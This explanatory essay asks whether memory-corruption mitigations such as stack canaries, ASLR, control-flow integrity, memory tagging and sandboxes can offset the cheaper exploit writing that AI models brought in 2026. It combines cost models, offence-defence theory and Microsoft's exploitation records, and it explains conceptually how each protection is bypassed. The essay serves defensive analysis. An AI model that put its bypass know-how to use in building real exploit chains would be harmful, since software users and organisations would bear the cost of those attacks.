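# Can exploit mitigations offset the advantage AI gives attackers?

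## What exploits are and how mitigations get in their way

An exploit is a program or an input that uses a flaw in software to get an attacker something they want, such as the power to run code on someone else's computer. Defenders have long relied in part on mitigations, which leave the flaw in place but make it harder or less reliable to exploit. Much of their value comes from the skilled work they require of an attacker, and in 2026 AI systems began to do that work cheaply. In April, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reported that Anthropic's new model had written exploits in hours that expert testers said would have taken them weeks. In May, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026) presented a test built on 898 real flaws. The strongest model exploited 157 of them with standard protections switched off, and models still succeeded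 now and then with the protections on. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (KBY Technologies, 2026) reports that by 1 December two AI models had solved the hardest hacking range that the UK's AI Security Institute has built. Can mitigations, together with programming languages that rule out whole classes of flaw, add to attackers' work as fast as AI reduces it?

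### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to make software do something forbidden. Carlini and colleagues call it "only a potential weakness" until someone writes an exploit for it. Finding a vulnerability and exploiting it are different skills. Finding one means reading code, or feeding a program strange inputs, until something breaks, and the usual evidence of success is an input that crashes the program. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that such a "proof of concept" shows that the bug is reachable, but not that anyone could do harm with it. They ran Anthropic's models on ExploitBench, a test by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley that divides the path from a crash to full control into 16 capabilities and checks each one automatically. Every model could trigger the flaws, but only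 the more recent ones could get any further than the crash.

The jump in AI ability in 2026 was clearest in exploitation. The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, and put Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) draws a less certain conclusion about discovery. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but spending on the search had also risen sharply, and the model found only one low-severity flaw in curl, a heavily audited piece of networking software. The distinction matters because mitigations make vulnerabilities harder to exploit but do nothing to stop people finding them.

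A zero-day is a vulnerability that someone finds or exploits before the software's maker has a fix. An N-day is a publicly known vulnerability whose fix exists but has not yet reached many of the machines that need it. Carlini and colleagues consider N-days in some ways more dangerous, because the fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can begin a mass attack as soon as they have written an exploit. Mitigations may be the only obstacle to an attacker with a zero-day, while for N-days they give people more time to install the fix.

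### Three responses to a flaw

The most obvious response to such a bug is to fix it. *Eternal War in Memory* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2014), a survey of attacks and defences, calls this clearly the best way to get rid of these bugs, because a programmer who repairs the code can also make the program recover gracefully from the error. But the survey also says that bugs are hard to find and take a lot of manual work to repair. Finding them has since become much easier. The Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October 2026, according to the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, quoted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). However, each fix deals with one flaw and protects only the machines that install it.

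A mitigation protects against flaws that nobody has found yet. *Mitigations and other real security features*, from the developers of the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, defines mitigations as tweaks that have little effect on normal operation and a huge effect during an attack. The developers want a mitigation to "fail closed", meaning that the program should crash at the first sign of corruption, because it cannot safely continue once something has overwritten its memory. A crash is unpleasant for the user, but less so than a break-in, and it produces a bug report that a programmer can use to write the fix. Because the program still crashes, a mitigation usually makes an attack less severe without stopping it entirely, so an attacker who could have taken over a server may still be able to knock it offline.

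The remaining option is to write the code so that the flaw cannot occur. Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Swift do this for memory corruption, the class of flaw that most mitigations target, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not touch. In 2014 Szekeres and colleagues dismissed wholesale rewriting as unrealistic because billions of lines of older code were in use. Official advice has since moved towards memory-safe languages. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency now describe them as the most comprehensive protection against memory corruption, in CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025). The protection still has gaps, because Rust lets programmers mark passages as "unsafe" and handle memory directly there, and software that interacts with hardware needs such passages.

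### Trigger

Operating systems, browsers and media players are written largely in C and C++, which leave it to the programmer to check every memory access. *A survey of Hardware-based Control Flow Integrity (CFI)* (2017) describes this as the languages' designers trading safety for performance. Suppose a messaging app uses a component written in C to decode pictures. The component reads the picture's size from the file, reserves a stretch of memory of that size (a buffer) and copies the picture's data in, but the programmer forgot to check that the data fits. If an attacker sends a file that holds more data than it declares, the excess overwrites whatever the program stores next to the buffer, which is called a buffer overflow.

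The other common error is a use-after-free, in which a program uses memory it has already released. Some part of the program keeps the old address after the memory is released for other uses, much as a hotel guest might keep a room key after checking out. When that part later uses the address, it reaches whatever is stored there now, possibly data that the attacker supplied. In the model of Szekeres and colleagues, every memory-corruption attack begins with either a pointer (a stored address) that strays outside its proper object or a pointer to an object that no longer exists.

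Triggering the error usually only crashes the program. Carlini and colleagues describe a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, that lets a crafted video write a few bytes past the end of a buffer. They expect the flaw would be hard for anyone to turn into a working exploit.

Memory tagging is the only standard mitigation that acts on the faulty memory access itself. The hardware gives each piece of memory a label, the program's pointer carries a matching label, and the processor blocks any access where the two differ. Neighbouring buffers carry different labels, so an overflow stops at the boundary. The system changes the label when it reuses a piece of memory, so old pointers to it no longer match. Tagging does not stop overflows inside a single allocation, such as from one field of a record into the next. It also allows any access that happens to carry the right label.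 Arm's version has only sixteen labels, so the scheme depends on attackers being unable to learn or predict them. A faster mode of operation is weaker because it reports mismatches with a delay, and an attacker can act before the report.

Tagging is also the newest of these protections, and most computers in use do not have it. Arm, whose processor designs run most phones, published the specification in 2019 as a tool for finding bugs, then published a stronger version in 2022. Google has offered tagging to Android users who join a programme for people at high risk. Apple made it permanent for the most exposed parts of the system in the iPhone 17, released in 2025, as its *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes.

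### Limited control of memory

Without tagging, the surplus picture data overflows into nearby memory. The attacker can now read or write a little memory, often just a few bytes and often not at a place of their choosing. Carlini and colleagues find that a single vulnerability in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, frequently permits one forbidden read or write, which is not much use alone when all defences are on. The attacker then has to extend this access. Corrupting one pointer can help, because a program that follows it may go on to corrupt others.

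The classic target is the return address, which tells the processor where to resume when a function ends. It is stored on the stack, the region of memory that holds each function's working data. An attacker who overwrites the return address can make the processor resume somewhere else. To prevent this, stack canaries place a secret value between the data and the return address. The compiler, the tool that translates source code into machine instructions, adds this value and a check that runs just before the function ends. An overflow that reaches the return address overwrites the canary first, and the program stops. Canaries do not catch a write that skips over them and lands directly on the return address, or errors elsewhere in memory, which include most use-after-free flaws. They also fail if the secret leaks. *Memory Simulations, Security and Optimization in a Verified Compiler* (2023)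 explains that, to save time, a compiler may add canaries only to functions that look vulnerable by some rule of thumb.

Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) places code and data at random addresses, so an attacker who can write anywhere in memory still does not know what lies where. The kernel's version, KASLR, changes the layout at every boot. Szekeres and colleagues judged ASLR the most comprehensive protection then in use against attempts to seize control of a program, but they found weaknesses in many implementations. Some left parts of memory at fixed addresses, and older 32-bit systems had too few possible positions to withstand guessing. The deeper limit is that the layout is no longer secret if a separate flaw, known as an information leak, lets the attacker read even one telling address.

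Carlini and colleagues use KASLR to explain exploit chains, in which an attacker uses several exploits in sequence because no single flaw gets past every protection. One flaw reveals the memory layout, and another lets the attacker write to memory. KASLR fixes neither flaw, but it means the attacker needs two flaws instead of one.

### Control of the program

Once attackers can write to a known place in memory, they next try to make the processor run instructions they choose. The oldest way was to hide machine code inside the input, here the picture, and divert the program into it. Non-executable memory ended this because the processor will not run anything from memory marked as data. Under the strict form of the rule, a program can write to a page of memory or execute it, but never both. Browsers compile web pages' scripts into new machine code as they run, so they need memory that breaks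 this rule, at least briefly. According to *Lockdown* (2014), canaries, ASLR and non-executable memory came into practical use together from about 2006. By 2023, the common Linux distributions turned on both ASLR and non-executable memory by default.

Attackers responded by reusing code already in the program. A large program contains nearly every instruction an attacker could want, and someone who controls where execution goes next can string existing fragments together. The three protections of 2006 stop code injection but cannot fully prevent this code reuse, as the survey *Control-Flow Integrity* (2016) explains. Control-flow integrity (CFI) tries to stop attackers from redirecting execution in the first place. An analysis works out in advance which destinations are legitimate for each jump or call that depends on a stored address, and a check at run time rejects all others. Martín Abadi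 and colleagues proposed CFI in 2005. Nine years later, Szekeres and colleagues wrote that no widely used technique enforced it, but *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses* (2025) lists it among commercially deployed defences, so it spread in the decade between. Its weakness is that the analysis has to allow too many destinations rather than too few, to avoid breaking working programs, and the check accepts any destination on the list. How permissive the list is varies a great deal between products.

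Some forms of CFI also do not check function returns. Shadow stacks do this by keeping a second copy of each return address in a separate place and comparing the two before the function returns. Intel has built them into its processors since 2020. Shadow stacks protect only returns, while pointer authentication, which Apple introduced in its A12 phone chip in 2018, can protect other pointers too. The processor attaches a short cryptographic signature to a pointer and verifies it before use, so a forged address fails the check. This protection depends on keeping valid signatures secret, and Apple acknowledges that its original implementation exposed timing differences that could have revealed them.

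All of these mitigations defend the path that execution takes through the program, but an attacker may not need to change that path. For example, a program may record in memory whether the current user is an administrator. An attacker who changes that value can make the program do something it should have refused, while execution still follows a legitimate path. Such data-only attacks can get past non-executable memory, ASLR and CFI, according to *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses*. Researchers have also proved them Turing-complete, meaning that in principle they can carry out any computation.

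Broader defences against exploits had been proposed by 2014, but the slowdowns that Szekeres and colleagues collected largely explain why the industry deployed only narrow ones. Among the narrow protections, canaries and non-executable memory each typically slowed a program by less than 1%, and ASLR by less than 10%. Checking the origin of every piece of data before use slowed programs by 100 to 200%, and full memory safety for C by 100 to 300%. Some other schemes slowed programs by only 10 to 25% but did not work with unmodified software libraries. Memory tagging is interesting largely because it moves a broad check into hardware, which may make the slowdown acceptable.

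### Escape from the sandbox

The attacker now controls the picture decoder. On a well-built system, the attacker still can't do much with it, because the decoder runs in a sandbox, a boundary that confines a compromised component. OpenBSD has a simple version of this. Developers split a program so that separate parts handle messy input and communicate with the network, and each part declares in advance which operating system services it needs. If a part requests any other service, it crashes.

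Browsers nest these boundaries. Chrome confines the code that displays a web page, and since 2024 it has by default put a second sandbox inside that code, around V8, the engine that runs the page's scripts. Wang and colleagues describe the inner sandbox as replacing raw addresses with numbered entries in a table, so that a corrupted object cannot simply point anywhere in memory. Neither boundary protects the data a component legitimately handles, so an attacker who takes over the part of the browser displaying a bank's website can see everything on that page.

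To go further, the attacker needs a flaw in the boundary or in the kernel beneath it, and must go through the same stages again against the kernel's own protections. Such exploit chains are expensive. Apple says the ones commercial spyware makers use against iPhones cost millions of dollars. They are also fragile, because a defender who blocks one step can often make the rest useless.

Whether AI makes an exploit chain easier to build depends on the kind of obstacle each link presents. Carlini and colleagues distinguish protections that work by friction, making an attack laborious, from hard barriers, which block a step unless the attacker has another flaw to exploit or knows a secret. They expect friction to lose much of its value, because a language model running at scale gets through tedious steps quickly, but they say KASLR and non-executable memory are barriers that should hold up. The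 same technique can fall into either category. ASLR is a barrier when the range of possible addresses is vast, but only friction on an old 32-bit system where an attacker can keep guessing. Attackers can also get past a true barrier with an extra vulnerability, and AI is making vulnerabilities easier to find.

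## Cost models of when a mitigation offsets cheaper attacks

A mitigation fully offsets AI if an attack costs as much with both AI and the mitigation as with neither. An attacker's cost has four main parts: the skilled labour of writing the exploit, the flaws it needs, the losses when a live attempt fails and the defender notices, and the work of updating the exploit when the target changes. AI lowers some of these far more than others.

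### What attackers pay for

Skilled labour has long been the scarcest part of an attack. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that before AI, the number of trained attackers limited the number of attacks, because there were far more vulnerable organisations than people able to attack them. They cite a 2017 study in which turning a vulnerability into an exploit took about three weeks on average. Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits* (2026), finds the same shortage in more recent figures. In 2025, about 4,000 vulnerabilities were rated "critical", but CISA added only about 240 flaws to its catalogue of those used in attacks. Assuming that critical flaws are generally exploitable, Chauvin attributes most of this 17-fold gap to attackers' lack of time.

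Labour is also the cost that AI reduces most. Carlini and colleagues report that two Linux kernel exploits, both built from known flaws, cost under $1,000 and under $2,000 in model use. Three weeks of work at an assumed $150 an hour would cost $18,000. The saving is roughly tenfold if those two flaws were about as hard to exploit as the average flaw in the 2017 study.

The cost of flaws is harder to pin down. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, give a formula for what it costs to find a flaw and show that someone could exploit it:

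cost per exploitable flaw = (C_G + C_V + C_I) / (N × π_s × π_e)

The top line adds up the costs of generating candidate reports (C_G), checking them (C_V) and working out what an attacker could do with them (C_I). N is the number of candidates, π_s is the share that are genuine vulnerabilities, and π_e is the share of those that are exploitable. Pesoli and colleagues wrote the formula for defenders, but much the same formula applies to attackers. Mitigations lower π_e. If they prevent the exploitation of nine out of ten otherwise exploitable flaws, an attacker has to find ten times as many flaws to end up with the same number of exploitable ones.

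AI lowers the costs on the top line, but an attacker may not be able to use a cheap finding. Carlini and colleagues spent under $20,000 on a thousand runs over OpenBSD and got several dozen findings, at a few hundred dollars each. The most serious one lets an attacker crash a machine but not take it over.

People who develop an exploit on their own machines can fail as often as they like and lose only time and computing, but a failure on someone else's machine may crash a program or set off an alarm. The security technologist Bruce Schneier pointed out in *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?* (2014) that every use of a secret flaw risks exposing it, and that the software's maker then issues a fix. A failed attack can therefore also lose the attacker the flaw. Making exploits easier to write does not reduce that risk, although it does make a lost exploit easier to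 replace.

Finally, exploits need upkeep because many depend on the exact version of the target. Carlini and colleagues expect that recompiling the kernel with different settings would break the details of their two exploits. Most of this upkeep is labour, so AI makes it cheaper too. If, hypothetically, adapting an exploit to each monthly update takes 50 hours at $150 an hour, upkeep costs $90,000 a year, and a tenfold reduction would bring that to $9,000.

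### A worked example

This example also uses invented figures. An attack needs two flaws at $50,000 each and 400 hours of labour at $150 an hour. Defenders then add a mitigation that makes attackers find a third flaw and work twice as long.

| Situation | Flaws | Labour | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No mitigation, no AI | 2 × $50,000 | 400 × $150 | $160,000 |
| Mitigation, no AI | 3 × $50,000 | 800 × $150 | $270,000 |
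| Mitigation, AI makes flaws and labour ten times cheaper | 3 × $5,000 | 800 × $15 | $27,000 |
| Mitigation, AI makes only labour ten times cheaper | 3 × $50,000 | 800 × $15 | $162,000 |

The mitigation raises the cost of the attack from $160,000 to $270,000, and a tenfold saving on everything then lowers it to $27,000. Restoring the original $160,000 would require a further increase of about sixfold, which would take four more mitigations as strong as this one, each making the attacker need one more flaw and twice the hours. With three more, the attack would still cost $126,000.

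In the last row, where AI saves labour but the price of flaws stays the same, the single mitigation is just about enough to offset the savings. So the result depends heavily on whether AI makes usable flaws cheaper, and much less on exactly how much labour it saves.

If AI saves on everything, the attack costs $16,000 without the mitigation and $27,000 with it, so the mitigation still raises the cost by 69%. But the same percentage increase deters fewer attacks when costs are lower, because attackers weigh the cost in dollars against what they expect to gain. A target worth $50,000 to an attacker is safe when the attack costs $160,000 but not when it costs $27,000. Murphy and Stone use this reasoning to explain that many poorly defended organisations have escaped attack because they were not worth the trouble.

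Attackers can reuse exploits, so a $270,000 exploit costs only $270 per victim if it works on a thousand victims. They can also get in without one, and Pesoli and colleagues list stolen passwords, deceiving staff and known flaws among the cheaper routes. A mitigation cannot make a break-in cost more than the cheapest route it leaves open.

### Live attempts

Memory tagging can impose a risk of failure on every attempt, however easy the exploit becomes to develop. A four-bit tag has 16 possible values, so a blind guess passes one time in 16, and an attacker fails 15 times on average before succeeding.

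How much those failures cost the attacker depends on whether anybody investigates them. Suppose defenders trace a share q of the failed attempts back to the flaws and fix them, so that the attacker has to build a new exploit chain each time. The attacker then needs 1 + 15q chains on average. If defenders trace every failure, the $27,000 attack costs $432,000. Tracing only one failure in three is enough to multiply the cost by six, the increase the example called for. If nobody investigates the crashes, q is zero and the attacker needs only one chain. An attacker who tries it once on each of a thousand phones would get into about 60 of them.

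These odds hold only if the attacker has to guess the tag. If another flaw reveals it, the attacker no longer has to guess, and tagging means only that the attack needs one extra flaw.

Most systems have several protections, and *Defense in Depth* (2019) offers a simple way to combine them. If each of n defences fails with probability p, independently of the others, and the attacker makes N attempts, the chance of at least one breach is:

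L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N

Many weak defences can therefore protect as well as a few strong ones. For example, with three defences that each fail 10% of the time, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 10% chance of getting through. If AI lets the attacker make 1,000 attempts, the chance rises to 63%, but a fourth defence of the same quality brings it back to 10%.

The defender is much worse off if AI makes each defence more likely to fail. Once p, the chance that a given defence fails, reaches 50%, it takes ten defences to give the protection that three gave before. These figures overstate the protection because real defences are not independent, and a single leaked address can help an attacker get past more than one of them.

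### Search with an automatic check

The security researcher Sean Heelan explains why AI would save so much on exploit writing in particular in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026). After an experiment in which AI agents wrote dozens of exploits for a small JavaScript interpreter, Heelan expects that a group's ability to write exploits will come to be limited by the number of tokens it can process (the units of text in which developers measure and sell model use) rather than the number of hackers it employs.

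A task works this way only if an agent can search for a solution without human help and can check quickly, accurately and automatically whether it has found one. Exploit writing meets both conditions unusually well. An exploit lets its author do something the program should have prevented, so a short script can test whether it works. The agent can then fail hundreds of times and keep whatever works. A protection that only adds steps gives the agent more to search, and in Heelan's experiment the budget limited that search before the models' ability did.

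Heelan points out a limit to the argument. Some of an intrusion has to be carried out inside the victim's network, including moving between machines, keeping access and taking data out. One wrong action there can alert the defenders and end the operation. Heelan thinks the experiment is less informative about these tasks and suggests watching how AI agents do at a similar job, running companies' live computer systems, where a mistaken command can destroy a database. If they can do that job unsupervised, they can probably also operate inside a network they have broken into. Chauvin is more pessimistic and expects AI intrusions to remain a serious problem even after the supply of flaws runs out.

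The same limit helps explain why secrets make good mitigations. An attacker can rehearse on a copy of the target, but the copy has its own random addresses and tags. Rehearsing doesn't reveal the ones on the victim's machine, so the attacker must leak or guess them.

Defenders can also try to make the attacker's search take more work. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) covers such defences, including code deliberately made hard to analyse and fake targets that use up an attacker's effort. The evidence on hard-to-analyse code is mixed, since its effect varies across AI vulnerability detectors.

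In *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, Mathias Payer, a co-author of the survey *Eternal War in Memory*, argues more bluntly that AI agents make tedious mitigations "useless", because an agent can start from a crash and improve its exploit bit by bit until it has a full chain. Payer expects exploits to become a cheap commodity and thinks agents currently favour attackers, although developers may end up with better code once they have dealt with the flood of bug reports.

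Pesoli and colleagues disagree about the price. They argue that the cost of producing an exploit limits the supply but does not set the price, which also depends on how useful and scarce the exploit is, whether the buyer gets it exclusively, the legal risk and the alternatives. Buyers of top-end chains pay for reliability, coverage of many versions and a low risk of detection, so Pesoli and colleagues do not expect the price of a working chain to fall to the cost of running a model. The two views are partly compatible, because an exploit that works on a test machine can become very cheap while one that works undetected on thousands of different phones stays expensive.

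### Hard barriers and second flaws

Payer's claim is about tedious mitigations and doesn't address how many mitigations are more than tedious. Carlini and colleagues distinguish friction from hard barriers, which fits the worked example. Friction adds hours to an attack, while a hard barrier forces the attacker to find another flaw or make a guess.

KASLR shows the difficulty with this distinction. Carlini and colleagues count it as a barrier, but an attacker can defeat it with a second flaw that reveals an address. That flaw doesn't have to be a memory error. They mention a case in which the kernel deliberately disclosed an address. The work KASLR adds for an attacker is therefore the work of obtaining an information leak. If AI cuts that work tenfold, KASLR loses as much of its value as a mitigation that only added hours to an attack.

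The distinction between friction and barriers still has some use. More effort reliably brings an attacker closer to a working exploit when the mitigation only adds friction, but an attacker facing a barrier may search for months and find nothing, because the system may not contain a suitable second flaw. Barriers also get stronger as defenders fix flaws, since each fix removes a possible second flaw, while friction stays the same.

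KASLR is harder to bypass when leaks of kernel addresses are scarcer. An attacker's chance of guessing a random memory tag stays at one in 16 even when flaws are plentiful, provided that none of them reveals the tag. Non-executable memory completely prevents attackers from running injected code, but they can reuse existing code instead, so today it mostly adds the labour of doing so.

### The offence-defence balance

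Scholars of war studied a version of this problem long before AI. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory relative to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. The equivalent for software is what an attacker must spend to break into a system relative to what the defenders have spent on it.

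Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked what happens to this balance when both sides invest more. In their model of zero-days, a system contains N flaws. The attacker's search finds A of them and the defender's finds D, each at random. The expected number of zero-days that the attacker holds is:

S = A × (N − D) / N

The number of zero-days an attacker can expect is the number of flaws they found multiplied by the share that the defender missed. If a system has 100 flaws and the two sides are equally good at searching, the attacker can expect nine zero-days when each side finds 10 flaws, 25 when each finds 50, nine when each finds 90, and none when each finds all 100. More searching by both sides helps the attacker until each side has found half of the flaws, and after that it helps the defender.

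Garfinkel and Dafoe's model treats AI as making flaws easier for both sides to find, so AI could shift the balance either way, depending on the starting balance. They assume that nobody adds new flaws and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. They find that related discoveries would favour the defender, and suggest that automated tools might well make discoveries more alike. In the long run, they expect defenders to win decisively if tools find most flaws faster than programmers create them.

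The model covers single flaws, but it is easy to extend to chains. Suppose each link in a chain has ten possible flaws, and the attacker and defender independently find the same share of them. The table shows the attacker's chance of having at least one zero-day for every link.

| Share of flaws each side finds | One link | Three links |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 94% | 84% |
| 90% | 61% | 23% |
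| 99% | 9% | under 0.1% |

Mitigations like KASLR add links to an attack by forcing attackers to find more flaws. Two extra links barely slow the attacker down when each side finds half of the flaws, but they make the attack nearly impossible when each side finds 99%. These mitigations are therefore weakest in the middle of the transition and strongest at the end.

One important simplification is that a flaw stops being useful to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, it stays useful until someone writes a fix and everyone installs it. Chauvin expects a bumpy 2026 and 2027 because every fix turns a zero-day into an N-day for the many machines that receive it late or never.

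Others doubt that there is a single balance to measure. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Andrew Lohn notes that "offence-defence balance" can refer to the incentive to attack, the damage done or the difficulty of attacking. He thinks it is more useful to ask how to shift the balance towards defence than who is ahead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that efforts to shift it can backfire, since tools that help defenders find flaws may also help attackers.

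### Sparse or dense vulnerabilities

Both the worked example and Garfinkel and Dafoe's model depend on how many vulnerabilities there are. In 2014, Schneier described the dispute over whether they are sparse or plentiful. If they are sparse, every fix makes software safer, because defenders can find and repair most of them. If they are plentiful, attackers and defenders will mostly find different ones, so fixing those that defenders find hardly slows attackers. Schneier thought they were plentiful but unevenly distributed, with some much easier to find than others. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, went unnoticed for two years before two researchers independently found it within two days of each other.

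Older evidence suggests that such overlap is rare. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite the security researcher Eric Rescorla, who argued in 2005 that attackers are unlikely to rediscover the flaws that defenders find, so searching for them does little to reduce the number of flaws attackers can use. *SoK* (2026), a survey of what language models have achieved in vulnerability research, cites an estimate that others rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. At that rate, about three-quarters of an attacker's zero-days would still be secret after five years.

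AI may change this by searching much more thoroughly. Chauvin describes a move from sparse sampling, where each side checks only a small part of the code and they rarely find the same flaws, to dense sampling, where both check nearly all of it and find mostly the same ones. Chauvin's best guess is that Mythos Preview, together with earlier tools, found 70–80% of the severe vulnerabilities in the code it reviewed, and that no later model will therefore find as many there.

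Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is even more confident. It had long considered eliminating exploits unrealistic and had aimed to make them so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them. After fixing 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview found, it declared in *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) that "the defects are finite". But it warned that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, and that bugs might then multiply as fast as tools find them.

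There is fairly good evidence that discoveries overlap more than they used to. In *HoF-Bench* (2026), ten inexpensive models found most of a set of real flaws that other AI systems had already found. This took repeated runs, and combining different models helped because each missed different flaws. The test made the task easier by giving the models the files that contained the flaws. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, lists among the project's problems duplicate reports, which come from several people running the same tools on it.

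There is less sign that flaws are running out. Stenberg also wrote in October that reports were not slowing down. According to Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* (2026), the number of vulnerabilities found per release of the Linux kernel rose from around 500 to nearly 2,000 between versions 6.9 and 7.2. The count would rise whether the supply of flaws was almost endless or was limited and being worked through quickly, so it doesn't settle the question, which *SoK* treats as open. Murphy and Stone add that one vulnerability often points to similar ones elsewhere in the same system, so attackers could use AI to prepare several exploits for one target and still have one that works after defenders fix a flaw.

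For now, then, it seems safer to assume that attackers can still find second flaws in large, older systems such as the Linux kernel. If so, the row of the worked example where both labour and flaws get cheaper is closer to the truth than the row where only labour does, although the price of usable flaws could fall by much less than a factor of ten.

### Predictions

Experiments, prices and records of attacks can test several of these claims:

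- If a mitigation works mainly by friction, AI agents with a large enough budget should do nearly as well with it switched on as with it off. If it is a barrier, their success rate should stay low however much they spend.
- KASLR should hold when an agent has only one flaw to work with, and fail when the agent can search the rest of the system for a second.
- Successful attacks on systems with memory tagging should seldom rely on guessing. They should use errors that tagging does not check, or leak the tags first.
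- If Payer is right, buyers should soon pay much less for exploit chains. If Pesoli and colleagues are right, single flaws should get cheaper while reliable chains against well-protected phones keep most of their price.
- If flaws are running out, the most heavily searched projects should see fewer new serious ones and a growing share of duplicates. This should happen sooner in code written in memory-safe languages.
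- If skilled labour was the bottleneck, AI should increase attacks on N-days and on weakly protected organisations first, and attacks that need long exploit chains much later.

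## How exploitation and exploit prices changed after earlier mitigations

Software makers had been adding mitigations for about twenty years before AI systems could write exploits. Changes in attacks over that period give a rough idea of how much a mitigation can hinder an attacker. The evidence is only rough because makers introduced several protections at once, attackers changed their aims, and the records cover only attacks that somebody noticed.

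### Microsoft's record of exploited flaws

According to Microsoft (2019), about 70% of the flaws reported in its products since 2004 and given a CVE, the public identifier for a vulnerability, are memory-safety errors. Slides by Miller (2020), a Microsoft security engineer, show that this share hardly changed from 2006 to 2019, while Microsoft added a series of mitigations to Windows. This is to be expected, because a mitigation leaves the flaw in place.

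The share of flaws that attackers exploited changed much more. In *Windows 10 Mitigation Improvements*, Weston (2016) counts the flaws that let an attacker run code remotely or gain extra privileges, and the subset that attackers exploited within 30 days of the fix.

| Year of fix | Serious flaws fixed | Known exploited within 30 days | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2006 | 121 | 24 | 20% |
| 2008 | 133 | 19 | 14% |
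| 2010 | 218 | 61 | 28% |
| 2012 | 141 | 25 | 18% |
| 2013 | 287 | 21 | 7% |
| 2015 | 414 | 18 | 4% |

Weston credits mitigations for the fall. In an earlier trends report on flaws that let attackers run code remotely, Microsoft found that the number exploited fell by 70% between 2010 and 2013. It thought two mitigations, ASLR and non-executable memory, were the likely reason.

Comparisons that start in 2010 exaggerate the decline in exploitation, because 2010 was an unusually bad year. From 2006 to 2009, attackers exploited between 18 and 25 of the serious flaws in Weston's data each year, and in 2015 they exploited 18. The number barely fell, but the share of flaws exploited fell from 17% to 4% because Microsoft was fixing three times as many.

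How much credit mitigations deserve therefore depends on how useful the extra flaws were to attackers. If they were as useful as the earlier ones, attackers would have exploited about 68 flaws in 2015 at the old rate, and something prevented 50 of those exploits. If researchers were mostly finding flaws that no attacker would have wanted, the share exploited would have fallen even without mitigations.

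ASLR and non-executable memory came into practical use from about 2006, but exploitation didn't peak until four years later, perhaps because people were slow to replace older versions of Windows. Other defences were changing too. PortSwigger's *Exploit mitigation can only go so far*, an account of Miller's talk at the BlueHat IL conference in 2019, says that exploitation had kept falling since 2010 and that worms such as Sasser no longer occurred regularly. One reason it gives is the firewall that Windows XP began to turn on by default. A firewall can keep an attacker's traffic from reaching a memory error without making the error itself any harder to exploit.

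The timing of attacks changed too. According to Miller's figures in MacSurfer's *Microsoft*, a news report of the talk, 90% of zero-days in Microsoft's products in 2018 were used in targeted attacks. The other 10% were used by people trying out demonstration code. It had also become uncommon for anyone to release an exploit for a flaw within 30 days of its fix. Mitigations could explain this pattern if they had made exploits too expensive for mass criminals but not for government spies. Faster updates could also explain it, because an N-day exploit is worth less when fewer machines lack the fix, and Microsoft had been working to get fixes installed sooner.

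Miller also found that only 40% of the Windows zero-days that attackers used from 2015 onwards worked against the latest version, according to MSPoweruser's *Study*. This figure comes closer than the yearly totals to isolating the effect of newer protections, but mitigations didn't necessarily stop the other 60%. Some attackers didn't need their exploits to work on the latest version because their targets ran an older one, and some of the flaws may not have existed in the newer code.

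All these figures leave out exploitation that nobody reported to Microsoft. Targeted attacks are harder to spot than worms, so a move from mass attacks to targeted ones would lower the count even if attackers exploited just as many flaws.

### Flaw types and techniques

The records are clearer about which flaws attackers used. *Trends and Challenges in the Vulnerability Mitigation Landscape* (Miller, 2019) describes a move over two decades from easily exploited stack overflows to expensive chains of several exploits. Microsoft fixed 31 flaws that corrupted the stack, which canaries protect, in 2006 and one in 2015. Over the same period, use-after-free flaws rose from 10 to 183, then fell to 98 in 2019. These counts cover flaws that people found, but PortSwigger reports the same change among flaws that attackers exploited soon after a fix. Most of those were use-after-free errors or corruption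 of the heap, the memory a program takes as it needs it.

The best account of this change from the attackers' side is *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study based on records of more than 200 zero-day exploits that one private group developed between 2002 and 2016. Ablon and Bogart call the group BUSBY and think its collection resembles what a sophisticated government might hold.

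Before 2007, the heap was harder to exploit than the stack, so most exploits used the stack and defenders protected the stack first. BUSBY's developers responded by moving to the heap, which was more complicated but had fewer protections. By about 2010, new heap protections had evened out the imbalance. Throughout these changes, the developers kept producing memory-corruption exploits at the same rate, and each exploit took about as long as before.

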